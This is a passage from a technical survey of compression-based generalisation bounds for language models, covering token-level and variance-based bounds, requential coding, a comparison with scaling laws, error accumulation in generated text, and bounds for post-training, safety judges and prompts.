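| Short vector only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, and they apply to fresh-document risk. But the compressed model's held-out loss is more than twice that of the ordinary network, and Lotfi and colleagues report that the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text.

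Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that larger models have better bounds. The four larger networks, with 354 to 849 million weights, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, all slightly below 12.12. The bounds did not improve steadily with size among these four, although the settings had been tuned thoroughly only for the smallest network.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

The token-level paper by Lotfi and colleagues replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the martingale argument. It divides the failure probability among the models according to code length, so the bound holds for all of them at once, including the model with the final weights, and not only for an average over checkpoints. In the formula, $m$ becomes the number of tokens, and the bound now applies to token-wise risk.

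With billions of tokens, ordinary quantisation is enough, meaning that each weight of a finished model is rounded to a few bits. Lotfi and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and to Meta's LLaMA2 models:

| Model | Tokens used for the bound | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 9 billion | 8.50 | 15.62 |
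| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The LLaMA2 models use about 2 bits per weight. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly which texts they trained on, but the bound doesn't require that knowledge, because the code describes the entire model.

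Within each family, the bound gets worse as the model grows. For LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight, the square root in the formula is about 0.064 with 7 billion weights and 0.20 with 70 billion. If the loss can vary by 20 bits, the penalties are 1.3 and 4.0 bits. The larger model's training loss is lower, but not by enough to offset its larger penalty.

A bound of 7.6 bits could reflect little more than common word sequences. To check this, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for tables of next-token frequencies. With one token of context, the table's bound was 10.5 bits, slightly better than the 11.1 bits for a GPT-2 model restricted to the same context. With two tokens, the table's bound was 15.3 bits and GPT-2's was 9.0. With four, the table's bound rose to 22.4 bits because it has to store so many separate frequencies, while GPT-2's fell to 7.9.

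### A bound that uses the variance of the loss

The square root makes the penalty large. Let $C$ be the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Training on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio known as *compute-optimal*, gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. At this ratio and 3 bits per weight, $C = 3\ln 2/20 \approx 0.104$ for a model of any size. If the maximum loss is 15.4 nats, the penalty $\Delta\sqrt{C/2}$ is about 3.5 nats.

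Finzi and colleagues reduced the main term from order $\sqrt C$ to order $C$. Let $X_k$ be the loss on token $k$ and $E_k$ its expected value given the preceding text. Let $Y_k$ be a forecast of the loss that uses only the preceding text. Finzi and colleagues use the loss that the model itself expects, which is the average over its own predicted distribution. Assume that $X_k$ exceeds $Y_k$ by less than $\Delta$, write $a_k = (Y_k - X_k)/\Delta$, and choose a number $s$ between 0 and 1. Now consider the product

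$$\prod_{k=1}^n (1+s\,a_k)\,e^{-s(Y_k-E_k)/\Delta}.$$

The conditional mean of $1+s\,a_k$ is $1+s(Y_k-E_k)/\Delta$, which is at most $e^{s(Y_k-E_k)/\Delta}$. Each factor therefore has a conditional mean of at most 1, and so does the whole product. By Markov's inequality, the product is at most $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n (E_k-X_k) \le \frac{\Delta\ln(1/\delta)}{sn} + \frac{\Delta}{sn}\sum_{k=1}^n v(s\,a_k), \qquad v(x) = x-\ln(1+x).$$

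For small $x$, $v(x)$ is about $x^2/2$, so the last term measures how far the losses are from their forecasts. If the forecasts were perfect, this term would vanish, and the bound would shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the training text. Freedman's 1975 inequality has a similar form but uses the true conditional variance, which is unknown for text.

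Adding the code length and the best smoothing weight gives a bound on the token-wise risk of the smoothed, quantised model:

$$\text{risk} \le \text{training loss} + C\ln V + \sqrt{2C} + \nu\sqrt C + \text{quantisation gap}.$$

The training loss is that of the original model, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\nu$ summarises the variation of the loss around its forecasts. The quantisation gap is the rise in training loss from rounding the weights. For 50,000 vocabulary items, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the terms are:

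| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Code length times the loss of random guessing, $C\ln V$ | 1.12 |
| Smoothing, $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.46 |
| Variation of the loss, with $\nu = 0.27$ | 0.09 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.77 |

Finzi and colleagues also arrive at about 1.8 nats, with a smaller $\nu$ of 0.1 and $C$ rounded up to 1/9. In their measurements, $\nu$ fell towards 0.27 as models grew. With a training loss of 2 nats, the guaranteed risk is about 3.8 nats, which corresponds to choosing among 43 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for the training loss.

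The smoothing weight $\alpha$ is substantial here, at about $C/(1+C) \approx 0.09$, so about one in eleven tokens sampled from the certified model would be drawn uniformly at random.

Finzi and colleagues computed the bound at 4 bits per weight for the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, but left out the largest because its quantisation failed. The bound improved with size, mostly because larger models had lower training loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the first two terms of the penalty add up to about 2.0 nats at every size, and only the much smaller terms for variation and quantisation shrink. The penalty can fall much further only if larger models need fewer bits per weight.

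### Requential coding

A network with a billion weights that has taken ten training steps contains very little information about its data, yet storing its rounded weights still takes billions of bits. *Prequential coding*, an idea from the 1980s, describes the training run instead. The sender and receiver start with identical models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, both train on that batch, and they continue with the next one. The receiver ends up with the trained model, and the total length of the message is the sum of the training losses.

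This code includes every unpredictable detail of the text. With 100 million weights, two billion tokens and an average loss of 3.5 nats, the code takes about 100 bits per weight, more than storing the weights at full precision would take. Finzi and colleagues subtracted the length of the text as encoded by the final model. The resulting estimate grew roughly as the square root of the model size, but no known code achieves it.

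Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a valid code that avoids paying for the unpredictable details. It describes a *student* model with the help of a *teacher* of the same architecture, which trains on real text. Each step works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using a random-number generator whose seed the decoder also has.
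2. The encoder accepts one candidate, by a rule that gives the accepted batch the same distribution as text sampled from the teacher.
3. The encoder writes down the number of that candidate.
4. The student takes one training step on the accepted batch.

The decoder starts with the same student, regenerates the accepted batch from its number and takes the same training step. It needs neither the teacher nor the real text.

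If a batch is $2^k$ times as likely under the teacher as under the student, the encoder has to look through roughly $2^k$ candidates to find one like it, and a number of that size takes about $k$ bits. With $Q_t$ for the teacher's distribution over batches at step $t$ and $P_t$ for the student's, the expected length of a message is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t) + 2\log_2\!\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)\big) + 5.21 \text{ bits},$$

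where the divergence is also in bits. When the two models agree, the message takes only a few bits, even if the batch contains half a million unpredictable tokens.

Writing the code out is impossible in practice. At one bit per weight, the code for a model with 100 million weights and two billion training tokens uses 0.05 bits per token, or about 26,000 bits for a batch of half a million tokens. Encoding one such batch would mean searching around $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates. Qiu and colleagues therefore sample each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student data with the same distribution, and add up the divergences. This takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. A generalisation bound only requires that the code exists. They estimate, with 99% confidence, that random variation in its length is below 1% for a model of this size.

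Two refinements shorten the code. Averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. The teacher also periodically restarts from the student's weights and trains on real text until it regains its previous loss. This usually produces an equally good teacher that is closer to the student.

For compute-optimal models, the code takes about one bit per weight. In the formula of Finzi and colleagues, this gives $C \approx 0.035$ and a penalty of about 0.69 nats, compared with 1.77 in the earlier example. In experiments with up to a billion weights, the number of bits per weight fell as a power law, so the penalty shrank with scale. The resulting bounds were better than those for a 4-bit code, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding to 4 bits does not degrade the model.

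The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher. The student learned only from the teacher's samples and never from the real text. For an existing model, this method could only certify a student distilled from it.

Qiu and colleagues also trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, because the code kept growing while the number of distinct tokens stayed the same. The rise agrees with the observation that repetition eventually causes overfitting, but it starts too early, since a few passes are normally almost as good as fresh text. The code never gets shorter, even if later training erases what the student learned from an early message, so the penalty rises with every step whether or not the model is overfitting.

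### Comparison with scaling laws

Engineers who want to know the test loss of a planned model use a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to smaller training runs. For a single pass, the usual form is

$$R(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^p} + \frac{B}{D^q},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens and $E$ the unavoidable loss. The constants $A$, $B$, $p$ and $q$ come from the fit. The formula predicts the loss before training begins, whereas a code-length bound needs the training loss and the code length of the finished model. It is also much closer to the truth. The gap after a single pass is extremely small in practice, while the bounds add between 0.7 and 2 nats. On the other hand, a scaling law has no guarantee, and nothing in the formula rules out a sudden failure at a larger size.

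Finzi and colleagues point out that scaling could have stopped working. If the generalisation gap did not fall at least as fast as the training loss, it would eventually dominate the test loss. A scaling law assumes that this does not happen, and a code-length bound can explain why it does not.

Their estimate of the information in the weights connects the two. It equals the area between the training curve and the final loss. If the loss follows the scaling law with the model size held fixed, this area is about

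$$\sum_{k=1}^D B\big(k^{-q}-D^{-q}\big) \approx \frac{q}{1-q}\,B\,D^{1-q}.$$

A published fit has $q = 0.37$, so the information per token is $C \approx 0.59\,B/D^q$. The term $C\ln V$ is then about 6.4 times the scaling law's data term and shrinks at the same rate. The smoothing term $\sqrt{2C}$ shrinks more slowly. With 100 times as much data, $C\ln V$ falls by a factor of 5.5 and $\sqrt{2C}$ by a factor of only 2.3, so the smoothing term eventually dominates. Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss could remove the smoothing term.

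### Training contexts and new documents

Apart from the SubLoRA results, all these bounds concern token-wise risk and do not apply to new documents. For a model with a billion weights, coded at one bit per weight and trained on 20 billion tokens from 20 million documents, the document-level formula gives a penalty of about 64 nats, far above the 10.8-nat loss from random guessing.

Token-wise risk is the right quantity for some uses, such as antibody design. Biologists often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which amino acids to substitute, so the contexts of interest can come from the training set. For such a model with 94 million weights, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing. A chatbot, however, constantly receives contexts that do not appear in any training text.

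### Errors in generated text

When a language model generates text, its context includes its own earlier tokens and any mistakes in them. Even a bound on the risk on fresh documents would not directly limit the resulting errors, because that risk measures prediction error in contexts that people wrote.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study when such errors accumulate. They measure the squared Hellinger distance $\int(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$ between the distributions of whole generated and real sequences, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. Earlier work shows that if the model class contains the true distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model with the lowest training loss has a squared distance of at most $2\ln(M/\delta)/n$, regardless of the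 sequence length $H$. Here $M$ is the number of models in the class and $n$ is the number of training sequences.

If the model class does not contain the true distribution, the errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give examples where the best model in the class has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the true distribution, but the model with the lowest next-token loss has a squared distance of order $\min\{1, \varepsilon^2H\}$.

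A model with lower average loss can produce documents that are easier to distinguish from real text. Suppose model A is perfect except on one document in a thousand, where its loss is 5 nats per token too high. Its average excess loss is 0.005 nats per token. Model B has an excess loss of 0.004 nats on every token, so minimising average loss selects B. Over 1,000 tokens, B's errors add up to 4 nats. If these errors are independent, some test on the whole document gives a positive result at least 63 percentage points more often for B's text than for real text. For A, the difference is about 0.1 points. An excess of 0.004 nats is far below the resolution of any of the code-length bounds.

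Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for every training objective that adds up losses token by token, the squared distance in the worst case exceeds the best possible one by a factor of order $H$. A different estimator reduces the factor to a constant but is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for models with fixed features and a trained output layer can avoid a factor that grows almost like a power of $H$.

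Cao and Vempala's guarantee for recurrent networks does not weaken with document length, which seems to contradict the preceding point. It concerns tests that examine $k$ tokens to distinguish real continuations from generated ones. A test's *advantage* $a$ is the difference between its average results on the two. If a test with advantage $a$ exists, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags reduces the model's loss by at least $a^2/(4k)$ nats per token. So if a slightly larger network cannot reduce the loss by that much, no test of limited size has that advantage.

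The two results are compatible because Cao and Vempala let the network grow until it is large enough, and because each of their tests starts from real text, so the model's errors can build up over only $k$ tokens. For an excess loss of 0.004 nats per token, like model B's, the advantage is at most $\sqrt{0.004\,k/2}$. This bound is 0.14 for ten tokens, but for 1,000 tokens it is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

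Their theorem is also far from practical. For $k = 10$ and an advantage of at most 0.1, the limit on the network's running time contains a factor of roughly $10^{4000}$, even if the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1. The theorem assumes that training minimises expected loss over the true distribution, so it does not cover the generalisation gap that a finite training set causes.

### After pre-training

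Bounds are easier to obtain for post-training than for pre-training. The examples are usually separate prompts, so it is more reasonable to treat them as independent. The outcome is often either right or wrong, so the loss is bounded without smoothing. The pre-trained model can be part of the decoder, so the description only has to cover the change in the weights.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers problems and a program checks the answers, for example by running tests on computer code. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had to deal with one complication, which is that the model samples its answers at random. They use the fact that adding suitable random noise to the scores of all tokens and picking the highest is equivalent to sampling from the softmax. If we draw all the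 noise in advance, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights. For $m$ prompts and $r$ sampled answers to each, the true accuracy is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than the measured accuracy minus

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+2\ln L+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $L$ is the compressed size of the weight change in bits. The length of the answers does not matter, because each prompt counts as one example however many tokens the model writes.

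To keep $L$ small, Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher by reinforcement learning with a moderately large set of adjustable weights. They then distil it into a student whose weight change depends on very few numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student's weight change is on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

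Zhu and colleagues tested their bound on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, using between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems in each of four fields: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Setting aside 10,000 of these problems as a test set would give a tighter guarantee, with a margin of 1.2 points. The bound is more interesting as evidence that a useful part of the improvement fits into a very short description.

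It is harder to set aside held-out data when there are only a few hundred examples. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) studied models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. Their most compact method adjusts as little as one number per layer. In a 32-layer network, storing each number in 2 bits with one shared 16-bit scale takes 80 bits, while using a separate scale for each layer would take 576. With 792 examples, the code-length formula gives a penalty of about 0.20 for the shorter code, including 11 bits to mark where it ends, and 0.51 for the longer one.

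Across five models and four datasets, this method had the best bound in all 40 comparisons. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning gave a vacuous bound every time. On the largest dataset, which had about 300,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning took 0.8 to 28 million bits. The compact judges had a guaranteed error of between 17% and 23% on that dataset, and their measured error was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

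If the model's weights stay fixed, a bound need only account for the instruction given to the model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses a language model's probability for the instruction as the prior, so natural phrasing gets a short code. For detecting hate speech, the instruction "Is this hate speech?" has a code length of 17.4 nats. With 160 examples, its error bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. A longer instruction, optimised for accuracy alone, had a code length of 83.3 nats and a vacuous bound.

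All the guarantees after pre-training require that the decoder, including the pre-trained model, not depend on the examples used for the bound, as Lamb and colleagues state explicitly. This condition is easy to violate because public mathematics problems and safety datasets may already be in the pre-training text. The original model may then have memorised some of the answers, and the short code for the weight change would not include that information. The bound also applies only to prompts from the same source. For a judge, even a new system prompt for the model it monitors changes the distribution of responses, so the guarantee must be recomputed.
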